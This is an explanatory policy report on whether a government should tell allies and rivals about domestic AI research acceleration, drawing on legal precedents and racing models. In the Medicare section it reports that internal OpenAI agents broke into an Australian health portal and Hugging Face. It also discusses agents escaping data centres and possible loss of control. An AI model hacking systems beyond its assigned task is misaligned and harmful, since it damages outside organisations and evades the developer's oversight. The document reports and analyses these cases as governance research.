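# Telling allies and rival states about a domestic warning of AI acceleration

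## What a warning of AI acceleration is and who might be told

AI acceleration is progress in artificial intelligence that speeds up because AI systems do a growing share of AI research. A domestic warning is a government's conclusion, based on information from its own agencies or from companies, that this is happening on its territory. The government can then send other states an acceleration notice, which describes a trend in research speed or capability before any harm has occurred. An incident notice reports a particular harmful event, such as an AI agent breaking into a foreign company's computers. The United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents in September 2026. No treaty specifies who must receive an acceleration notice.

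For now the decision falls mainly on the US government, because the companies with the most capable models are American and their nearest competitors are Chinese. In its August 2026 report *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, put the American lead at about eight months, where lead means the time a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. China is the rival here because it competes for the lead and is not a security partner.

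### How AI systems speed up AI research

Building a new model takes engineering, such as writing code, setting up the machines and monitoring the training run. It also takes judgement about which experiments are worth the time and computing power, which researchers call taste. A model that codes well speeds up the engineering, and one with some taste also speeds up the choice of experiments. The next model then arrives sooner and does more of the work on its own successor. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check a new model before it helps to build another. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the stage at which an AI system designs its successor with no human involved. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote on 30 November 2026 that AI could not yet do this but might be able to "in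 the near future". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes the passage with some scorn.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers shipped on average eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that went into production, according to The Decoder. If coding used to take a share *s* of working time and AI makes it *k* times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of 1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*), a result known as Amdahl's law. For example, if coding took half the time and became eight times faster, the whole job would go about 1.8 times faster, and even instant coding would only double its speed. Anthropic has run into this limit, and human review of Claude's code is the new constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Kwa, a researcher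 at the evaluation group METR, also reasons from such bottlenecks when he discusses the eightfold figure, though he notes that colleagues disagree with his modelling.

The formula also shows why people worry. If AI takes over reviewing and much of the experimental work, raising *s* to 0.9, the same eightfold gain on each task makes the whole job almost five times faster. A government that wants to know how fast AI development is moving therefore needs to know how much of the work AI does, as well as how well it does one part. Even then the answer is uncertain. IFP allows that full automation might only sustain the present trend if computing power runs short or research effort brings diminishing returns.

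### What a government can see of it

Companies hold most of what a government could learn, and US law does little to make them disclose it. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish safety frameworks that cover models in internal use, but IFP notes that neither requires any disclosure specific to automated research. Two federal bills would go further. The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June 2026, would require developers to report an internal model that has shown, unprompted, that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. The FRONTIER Act, from July, would require them to send the Commerce Department confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Congress had passed neither bill when IFP wrote, so agencies depended largely on what companies chose to tell them.

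Agencies can also run tests, most naturally through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body for which IFP wants at least $84 million a year and the right to place staff inside the companies. Some public tests come close to measuring whether AI is speeding up AI development. PostTrainBench measures how far an AI system can improve another, openly available model. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, records in *Import AI 468* a top score of 9.9% in September 2025 and 44.7% in August 2026, against a human baseline of 51.1%. But testing is getting harder as the results get more interesting, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) acknowledge for METR's own measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Tests of an AI system's ability also don't measure what a company gets done with it. Anthropic conceded in June 2026, in *When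 AI builds itself*, that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that only evidence from inside the companies can.

That leaves compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI systems. An agency can count chips and measure power, and with a company's cooperation it could learn how the company divides its capacity between research and paying customers. These facts are useful, but an agency that watched only the growth of training compute would have missed the best-documented acceleration so far, because compute did not drive it.

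### The evidence at the end of November 2026

That acceleration is Anthropic's. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 17 September the company gave a figure for Claude's part in its research. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes the method. Anthropic drew some 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July to be graded on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely alone. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction and a human supervises, up from under 1% in February. No task reached AL5. Claude studied how the tasks were done, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades, so the index depends on the judgement of the system it measures.

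OpenAI made a comparable claim on 6 September in its post *Research acceleration*. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached an "automated research intern", meaning a system that works under human direction and completes well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. Help Net Security reported that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. OpenAI's next target is an automated researcher by March 2028, and it claims "strong progress" towards this, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI also published figures on how its pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, has improved over time, and proposed that other developers do the same as a way to pace the field. None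 of this provides an outside estimate of how much faster OpenAI now works.

The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is crossed when AI assistance doubles the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. In its August risk report, Anthropic held that its models had not reached this threshold. METR (2026) had already judged that the company's February self-assessment did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. Anthropic then gave METR access from 12 August to 29 October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, reached a different conclusion from the August report. On Anthropic's own benchmark index, scores since October 2025 had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in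 training compute was not the cause, and tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Five days later, on 10 November, Anthropic changed its position and declared the threshold met in an amendment to its share prospectus. It based this on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner (2026) observes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that this is compatible with the document the company had issued a day earlier for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In that document the company judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".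 The earlier finding of no sustained doubling is no longer the company's view.

The evidence for the doubling is weaker than the headlines suggested. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The index also favours tasks with answers that are easy to check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caveat that the baseline years may have been unusually slow, and its low opinion of the staff polls in which employees claimed to work up to twelve times faster. Epoch AI, which benchmarks models independently, saw no recent speed-up as of August. This is probably because the new trend shows clearly only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, as the newsletter writer thezvi argues in *AI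 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. So there is decent evidence that one company has sped up a good deal and that AI is the main reason, but much less evidence on whether the industry as a whole has sped up.

### What foreign governments can already read

All of this is public. IT之家 had reported the 26% figure in Chinese by 7:19 a.m. Beijing time on 18 September, within hours of the announcement. A foreign ministry that reads the trade press already knows that Anthropic believes it is doubling its pace, what METR thought of that claim, and that Amodei has postponed training the company's next model by at least six weeks.

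A reader abroad does not know why the pace has doubled. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, defending the cuts because the details would give "a roadmap for others to go faster". Tech Trenches complains that outsiders cannot check the six-week delay either, since nobody else saw the original date. METR also examined only one company, so a reader abroad has no comparable account of OpenAI or Google.

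A government could fill these gaps by comparing developers with each other, vouching for a finding, and saying what the state intends to do next, which no company can do. It could also disclose the cause of the speed-up, which would be the most convincing evidence but also the most useful to a competitor.

### Who might be told, and what each could do

Close allies could check the finding, especially those with their own technical body, such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They could look for the same signs in companies in their territory and strengthen the defences of their banks, hospitals and power grids before more capable models spread. They would also want a say in the response.

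Some states matter because of what they make or host. The Netherlands and Japan build the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea manufacture the chips. These governments would hear a warning as the start of a request to tighten controls on China. IFP attributes the eight-month lead to having roughly ten times as much compute as China, and estimates that stricter controls could raise the ratio well above a hundred and add several months. Host countries matter too. The White House has asserted that Moonshot AI of China trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips through cloud services in Thailand, and a Thai government that knew what was at stake could watch such contracts more closely.

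The rival has the widest range of responses. Beijing could examine its own laboratories for the same trend, prepare its defences, or offer to match a slowdown. It could also spend heavily on catching up, or try to steal the model. IFP judges that AI companies cannot currently stop a well-resourced state from taking the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model.

International bodies can do less with a warning, and a warning sent to them would soon reach everyone. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together countries with national AI institutes. It could agree on how to measure acceleration, so that governments don't have to argue about whose index to use, but it cannot make a developer do anything.

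### What researchers have asked of governments

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to "support an international effort" to build the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development deliberately. Anthropic had called in June for a verifiable way to slow or pause the field worldwide, and the philosopher William MacAskill has proposed an international convention.

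IFP assessed the letter's claims separately. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are approaching full automation of their research, and thought the claims about danger and pacing were harder to measure but impossible to rule out. It recommended 23 preparatory measures that it considers worth taking even if the danger proves small. Two of them concern other countries. Recommendation 22 is to use the US–China dialogue on AI to draw up common guidelines for managing the risks of automated research, and to begin discussing which verification technologies each side would accept and whether a third party should do the auditing. Recommendation 23 is for countries with national AI institutes to work together on the same guidelines and techniques, and for the existing network of institutes to cooperate with China's institute as well.

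These are sensible preparations, but neither recommendation covers what to do when a warning comes. IFP wants US intelligence agencies to warn American leaders about dangerous developments in China, but does not say whether those leaders should warn China about similar developments in the United States.

### An invented case

The following invented case tests the arguments about that moment. On day 0 a US agency concludes that one American developer's research pace has doubled within a quarter, and that the nearest Chinese developer is about six months behind. No harm has occurred. The six-month gap is within the range of real estimates. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

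If the American developer keeps its new pace and the Chinese developer keeps its old one, the six-month lead grows by a month every month and reaches nine months after a quarter. If the Chinese developer learns how to double its pace too, it can do the six months of work that now separate them in three. The agency may also be wrong about the doubling. METR needed eleven weeks inside a cooperative company to reach an estimate that it said could be anything from 1.3 to 3, and there are very few new models to measure in a single quarter.

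## Notice, consultation and existing duties to warn other states

On day 0 of the invented case, the US agency has an estimate that may be wrong and no harm to point to. If its officials decide to tell London or Beijing anyway, they must choose what kind of message to send, because some kinds limit what the sender can do afterwards.

### Notifying, consulting, sharing evidence and negotiating

When a state notifies another, it shares information without asking for the other's view. For example, a US official might tell a Chinese counterpart that one American developer has doubled its research pace. The official must be accurate and correct the estimate if it turns out to be wrong, but has not promised to slow anything down. The United States cannot later claim that it didn't know about the speedup.

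Consultation means asking for the other state's view before deciding what to do, so the sender has to hold off deciding until an answer can arrive. In 2001 the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts and codifies international law, adopted articles on preventing cross-border harm. Under them, a state that plans a hazardous activity waits up to six months for the affected state's reply before it authorises the work. In the invented case, the entire American lead is six months, so if the developer paused while Washington waited, its Chinese competitor could catch up before Beijing had answered. A consultation about AI acceleration would have to be much quicker, or else deal only with safeguards while the research went on.

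Sharing evidence means handing over the data behind the claim. This doesn't commit the sender to any future conduct, but the sender cannot take the data back. In AI research, the data may also show a competitor how to get the same speed-up, which is why Anthropic redacted so much of what METR saw.

Negotiation commits the sender to the most. A government that offers to slow its developers if the other side does the same must be able to deliver if the other side accepts, which for Washington means having some power over private companies. A warning that comes with a request also looks like a bargaining move, so the recipient has more reason to doubt the facts in it. The official in the example could easily start a negotiation by accident if he adds that he hopes Beijing will show restraint too, because Beijing may reasonably ask what it would get in return.

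### Why a trend is harder to report than an incident

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network. An incident notice can name the hospital, the date and the flaw the agent used. The hospital can then check its logs and fix the flaw. If a rule sets a deadline, everyone can work out roughly when the period began.

An acceleration notice is not based on such an event. METR's finding about Anthropic compares two periods of growth, and no single day marks the change. There is also no outside victim that could confirm the account from its own records. The recipient has no specific vulnerability to fix, and can only strengthen its defences in general or change its own AI policy.

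Governments also have no agreed threshold, and even a written one can leave the date of crossing unclear. METR thought that Anthropic's mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, but Anthropic declared the doubling threshold in its policy met only on 10 November. A rule requiring notice within a day of the crossing would have had two defensible starting points almost four months apart.

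### Four existing duties to warn

International law already obliges states to warn each other about some dangers that arise on their territory. The four rules below come from the *Corfu Channel* judgment of 1949; the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which states adopted in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster; the International Law Commission's 2001 articles; and the International Health Regulations of 2005, which bind nearly every country and operate through the World Health Organization (WHO).

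| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Corfu Channel* (1949) | The state knows of a danger in its waters to other states' ships | In time for ships to avoid it; Albania had about two hours | The existence of the minefield, and a direct warning to approaching ships |
| 2001 articles, planned or continuing activity | An assessment shows a risk of significant physical harm in another state | "Timely", and before the state authorises the activity | The risk, the assessment and the technical information behind it |
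| 2001 articles, emergency | An emergency arises from such an activity | Without delay, by the fastest means available | All relevant information that the state has |
| Nuclear accident convention (1986) | An accident causes, or is likely to cause, a release that could matter for safety in another state | "Forthwith" | Nature, time and place; then the cause, expected course, weather and protective measures |
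| International Health Regulations (2005) | An event meets two of four criteria, or involves one of four named diseases | 24 hours after the state assesses the event | Public health information and measures taken; then laboratory results, cases and deaths |

The *Corfu Channel* case arose after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters on 22 October 1946 and 44 men died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible by eleven votes to five, according to the summary of its *Corfu Channel Case (Merits)* (1949). The Court never established who laid the mines, but it found that Albania must have known about them and gave no warning. The treaty on mines applied only in wartime, so the judges relied on general principles, according to IILJ's *Summary of and extract from Corfu Channel Case United Kingdom v. Albania* (2016). These included every state's duty not to allow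 its territory "knowingly" to be used for acts that violate the rights of others.

This is the best argument that a duty to warn could exist for a technology that no treaty covers. It would apply to an AI agent that was attacking foreign systems from an American data centre while the US government knew and kept quiet. It does not easily apply to acceleration, because a minefield is a fixed and immediate danger to ships that enter it, while a company that does its research faster violates nobody's rights.

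Under the judgment, the duty to warn also depends on what the government knew. The Court inferred that Albania knew from the close watch Albania kept on the strait, and the Soviet judge, Krylov, objected that "one cannot condemn a State on the basis of probabilities", as the commentary *Corfu Channel Case* records. With AI, a written warning from a government's own agency would establish that the government knew, which gives a cautious government a reason not to commission one.

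The 2001 articles come closer because they deal with risk. The commentary to an earlier draft, the International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (1998), places prevention in the phase before harm occurs. The final articles apply to activities that international law does not prohibit and count a small chance of disaster as a risk. They also require the state to assess the risk, so a state gains less by not looking for it, and they allow for dangers that are not obvious from the start. Another text by the Commission extends notification to risks appreciated only "at some later stage", which fits AI acceleration fairly well.

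The articles cover only harm caused by an activity's physical consequences. According to the Commission's commentary, this excludes the effects of a state's economic and monetary policies. If an AI agent shut down a neighbour's power grid, a lawyer could argue that the harm was physical, but the loss of jobs or of a research lead would not qualify. The articles also let a state withhold information vital to its national security or its industrial secrets, provided it cooperates in good faith on the rest. In an acceleration notice, that exception could cover most of the evidence.

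The articles have limited legal force in any case. Pemmaraju (2023), who was the Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, writes in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* that the UN General Assembly merely "took note" of them. Part of their content has become law by another route. In 2015 the International Court of Justice held, in a dispute between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, that a state whose environmental assessment confirms a risk of significant cross-border harm must notify and consult its neighbour in good faith where this is necessary to decide on preventive measures. Nobody has yet extended that reasoning from rivers and wetlands to software.

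The nuclear convention is much more concrete. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union announced the accident on the evening of 28 April, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. States adopted the convention five months later. It covers private operators as well as government ones, and it requires notice even when a release is only likely, so a state cannot wait until radiation has crossed the border. The notifying state must also keep its information up to date and respond promptly to requests for consultation, so consultation follows the notice and doesn't delay it.

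But the convention requires both an accident and a radioactive release, and AI acceleration involves neither. Moscow also could not have kept Chernobyl secret for long, because Swedish instruments detected the radiation. No foreign instrument measures the pace of work inside an AI company, though a leak might reveal it. The convention makes notice of accidents with nuclear weapons voluntary, and governments would probably want a similar exception for military AI.

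The health regulations are the most useful procedural model. A state must notify the WHO if an event meets at least two of four criteria: it seriously affects public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it might spread internationally, or it might lead to restrictions on travel or trade. States could apply a similar test to AI acceleration without first agreeing on exactly how many times faster research must become. Under the health regulations, a state must notify within 24 hours of its assessment, and a separate provision gives it 48 hours to assess urgent reports, so it cannot delay indefinitely.

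The regulations also let a state that lacks the information to complete the test consult the WHO in confidence. A similar option would suit the agency on day 0, when it has a worrying estimate with a wide margin of error, but AI has no equivalent of the WHO with the standing to receive such a message. A more basic difference is that a new virus threatens the country that reports it as much as any other, whereas an acceleration notice describes something that may be giving the sender an advantage. A rival would therefore wonder why the sender was telling it.

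### The penalty for candour

South Africa's experience in November 2021 shows that a state can suffer for reporting quickly. The country reported a heavily mutated variant of the virus that causes COVID-19 to the WHO on 24 November, and its scientists announced the finding publicly the next day. That evening Britain said it would stop flights from South Africa and five neighbouring countries. On 26 November the WHO named the variant Omicron, and the United States announced restrictions on eight countries in southern Africa. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the restrictions amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing.

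The bans did not keep Omicron out. Scientists in the Netherlands soon found it in samples taken there on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa had reported it. Tulio de Oliveira, who led much of the South African sequencing, warned that the loss of flights threatened his laboratories' supply of chemicals. Under the health regulations, such measures should be no more restrictive than the reasonable alternatives, but the regulations set no penalty for ignoring this. It is hard to know whether the episode has made any country slower to report since then, because there is little record of reports that were never sent.

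The lesson also applies to AI companies. South Africa found the variant early because it was monitoring closely. Among AI developers, Anthropic gave METR access for eleven weeks, so the US government could say more about Anthropic than about any other company. An acceleration notice based on that evidence would put pressure on Anthropic and little on a competitor that had measured nothing. Other companies would see this and might be less willing to allow similar evaluations. A government that wants early warnings from its developers would need to protect the ones that supply them, and states that want early warnings from each other face the same problem.

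### The Medicare portal case

Even notifying a friendly country of an incident can go badly. In 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI got into a website of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government tabled in parliament on 23 November.

The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had set it to research medical spending. In the early hours of 19 June, Canberra time, the agent tried and failed to reach non-public data at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the agency Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI did not notice until it reviewed billions of earlier runs, after its agents had attacked Hugging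 Face, an American AI company, in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August.

The company then waited another 29 days. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. The email explained how the model had made the server carry out its instructions, reported no evidence of access to patients' records, and offered a briefing. Staff saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email was sent. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal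 penalties*.

The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 to report it, and the report took another nine days to reach the office through the Australian government. A rule requiring a report within 24 hours of discovery would have removed most of the reporting delay, but it would not have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner. It would also have done little to shorten the last nine days, because the message went to the wrong place.

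Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. CNN's *Rogue OpenAI agents targeted three separate US government websites* reports that Altman told the UN Security Council the same week that governments must hear about failures quickly and reliably if other countries are to learn from them in time to prevent a disaster. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, began his evidence to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October with an apology. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected. He now thought "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the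 breach if OpenAI had not written.

Kwon's reason for waiting deserves some sympathy, and it would weigh more heavily on anyone drafting an acceleration notice. OpenAI could in principle have finished collecting the facts of the break-in, but an estimate of research speed changes with every new model, so an official who waits for a complete picture will never send the notice. The harm in Australia was also small, and the recipient was a close American ally with good reason to take the message calmly.

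### What the AI laws require of states

No rule set a deadline for OpenAI's message. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament that reporting such incidents is currently voluntary, as ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports from Reuters. Australia intends to change this, and on 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review. One, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". Another is to explore protections for developers that come forward. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. Legislation is due in 2027, and the planned regulator could fine companies that fail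 to notify the government "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Companies would owe all of these duties to the Australian government. None would require the US government to warn Australia, or Australia to warn any other state. Laws already in force elsewhere work in much the same way. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act will add a 72-hour rule when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. China's rules on cybersecurity incidents require reports to Chinese regulators.

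The European Union's AI Act goes furthest. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A national authority that finds a risky, non-compliant AI system must also inform the Commission and the other member states if it thinks the problem extends beyond its own territory. But this duty concerns products that break the rules and does not extend to informing countries outside the Union, so it would not require France to tell Britain or the United States that a French laboratory had doubled its research pace.

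The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is meant for a wider membership. Its parties would exchange information on AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but only "as appropriate", with no defined trigger or deadline, and they would not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing lets the two governments send each other messages but does not legally oblige them to. The agency in the invented case therefore has no deadline to meet on day 0, and whether Beijing hears anything will depend largely on what American officials expect Beijing to do with the news.

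## Whether telling a rival leads to racing or restraint

Suppose that on day 0 Washington tells Beijing that an American developer has doubled its research pace. Beijing would learn that the work is becoming dangerous, because each new model arrives sooner and leaves less time to check the previous one. It would also learn that using AI to do AI research works, and that the Americans are ahead. The danger gives Beijing a reason to slow down, and the success gives it a reason to copy the Americans. Careful drafting cannot hide the success, because the doubled pace is the evidence for both.

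How Beijing interprets the notice depends on what it already believed. Anthropic's figures are already public. If Chinese developers are automating their research as fast as they can, learning that automation works will hardly change their plans, and the US government's worry may be the only new information. If Chinese officials had dismissed the figures as salesmanship, they would learn from an official notice that the US government believes the figures.

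### The argument that Beijing would race

This argument starts from the claim that Beijing would believe the doubled pace more readily than the danger, because the pace is measured while the danger is largely a forecast from the competitor that would gain most if China slowed down. That is plausible, but the evidence of danger now includes more than forecasts. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal in 2026, and Chinese developers who train similar systems can look for the same behaviour in their own.

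The argument also depends on the assumption that knowing something works makes it easier to do. A Chinese developer who was unsure whether automated research justified the computing power could commit to it once told that it works. But it is already public that the approach works to some degree, and a follower still lacks the method and the chips. The notice need not describe the method, and if IFP is right that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, greater commitment alone won't close that gap quickly.

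Finally, Beijing would have to see second place as so bad that the danger no longer matters. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models this as a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a catastrophe would ruin both sides. If the rival will press ahead anyway, the catastrophe may come whether or not a player holds back, so the danger drops out of the comparison and only the prize is left. The paper calls this the "cancellation effect". In this model, a greater danger does not deter the race and even widens the range of conditions in which players deploy a system at an expected loss.

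The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the rival will race anyway. The danger cancels out only if holding back leaves the rival's conduct unchanged. If the rival would see the restraint and match it, holding back reduces the danger, and the size of the danger matters again. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing against an opponent who is not racing gains less than people assume, partly because even a lone racer could lose control of AI systems that rapidly improve AI systems. In its revised table of payoffs, an actor who races alone gets three units, the same as if nobody races.

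### The argument that Beijing would hold back

A warning will produce restraint only if Beijing accepts that the danger reaches China. This is fairly easy to accept, since an agent that escapes from an American data centre can attack Chinese systems as well as Australian ones. But it gives Beijing a reason to want the Americans to stop, rather than a reason to stop its own work. The most advanced system on day 0 is American. A Chinese pause would not make that system safer, and would help mainly by letting the Americans pause without losing their lead.

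Beijing must also be able to slow its own developers. It has more direct power over them than Washington has over American companies, but it would still need to know what they were doing internally. METR's work at Anthropic shows that finding this out can be slow.

And Beijing must expect the Americans to match its restraint, which a bare notice does not promise. People who run the AI companies also see this as the hard part. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed, but added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange and models why two developers that would both like to stop might fail to.

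Beijing's choice therefore depends on four estimates: how dangerous further development is, how large the gap is, how quickly it would notice an American slowdown or a secret sprint, and how likely Washington is to reciprocate restraint. A warning could change all four at once. Formal models help because they can vary one estimate while holding the others fixed. None of the models below includes a government sending a message, so a warning matters in them only if it changes what the players believe.

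### The hazard estimate and the decision to stop

Fudenberg and Koh model two identical firms that advance at the same speed until each decides to stop for good. A disaster could permanently end both firms' profits. Its yearly rate, called the hazard rate, rises as the leading firm advances and falls to zero once both firms have stopped. Each firm earns more the further it advances and less the further its rival does.

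A firm that continues scaling for a moment longer raises all its future profits by some percentage but risks losing them all. It should therefore continue while its proportional gain from scaling exceeds the hazard rate, and stop when the two are equal. For example, suppose that scaling adds 50% a year to a firm's profits, whatever its rival does, and that the hazard rate starts at zero and rises by 10 percentage points a year. Both firms stop at year 5, when the hazard rate reaches 50%. They need no contract, because each can see whether the other has stopped, and neither has anything to gain from continuing after its rival stops at year 5.

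By year 5, the chance that disaster has already struck is 1 − e^(−1.25), or about 71%. The firms stop later than would be best for them both. If a year of the rival's progress cuts a firm's profits by 25%, the two firms gain only 25% a year when they advance together, and both would do better to stop at year 2.5, when the accumulated chance of disaster is about 27%.

A warning can change a rival's estimate of the hazard, the gain, or both. If it convinces a Chinese developer that the hazard rises by 20 points a year, the developer stops in year 2.5 instead of year 5. If it convinces the developer that automated research is worth 80% a year, the developer stops in year 8. If the developer comes to believe in both an 80% gain and a hazard that rises by 16 points a year, it still stops in year 5. In this example, a warning restrains the rival only if it raises the estimated hazard by a greater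 proportion than the estimated gain.

The effect of a warning also depends on the kind of danger it describes. Fudenberg and Koh sketch a case in which the systems already built stay dangerous after development stops. A firm then stops when its gain falls to *h*′ / (*r* + *h*), where *h* is the present hazard rate, *h*′ is how fast it is rising, and *r* is the rate at which the firm discounts future profits. Suppose a firm has a gain of 40% a year and a discount rate of 10%, and the hazard rises by 10 points a year. If the present hazard is 10%, the threshold is 50% and the firm stops. If the present hazard is 30%, the threshold drops to 25% and the firm carries on, because it has less expected future profit to protect. A notice that persuaded Beijing that AI was already out of control could therefore do harm. It would be better to explain how much the next step would add to the danger.

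### The gap estimate, and when more information raises risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models what happens when competitors learn about each other's capability. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The project succeeds with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A high *μ* means capability counts for more than cutting corners. Hostility, *e*, runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

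Their formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

| Hostility (*e*) | Weight of capability (*μ*) | Neither team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

The risk is always lowest when teams don't know even their own capabilities, so a government's discovery of its own acceleration can add to the risk before it tells anyone. Notifying Beijing moves the situation from the fourth column towards the fifth. At full hostility, that move raises the risk once *μ* passes 1. At half hostility, it lowers the risk until *μ* reaches about 1.7 and raises it after that. When capabilities are private, a team cuts corners only if it knows that it is weak, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When capabilities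 are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the other team is close behind, however strong both of them are.

In that model the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) makes the players states and adds luck. Its measure of decisiveness, *m*, is how reliably a small advantage in performance wins the race. The paper finds that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the case it plots, with hostility of 0.9 and *μ* of 1.44, public knowledge becomes riskier at *m* = 6. At that level, a state whose score is 0.1 higher, a tenth of the range of safety, wins about 65% of the time, and a state with a lead of 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. When luck matters more, cutting corners on safety improves a state's chance of winning by less, and the main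 effect of openness is that states which discover a wide gap compete less.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of a narrow gap with Sputnik. The Americans knew the Soviet Union had a satellite programme but underestimated it, and President Eisenhower had not made speed a priority. After the Soviet launch in October 1957, he gave the delayed American project priority, and the United States had a satellite in orbit within four months. By contrast, Khrushchev's unproven boasts about missile production led Washington to believe it was far behind, and it rapidly built up its own missiles. These cases show the mechanism is possible, but they are weak tests of the model because wounded pride would also explain much of the reaction to Sputnik.

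Hostility also matters in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, where a follower that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The paper cites a 2021 result by Stafford and colleagues that a wider gap between leader and follower lowers the risk when hostility is low and raises it when hostility is high.

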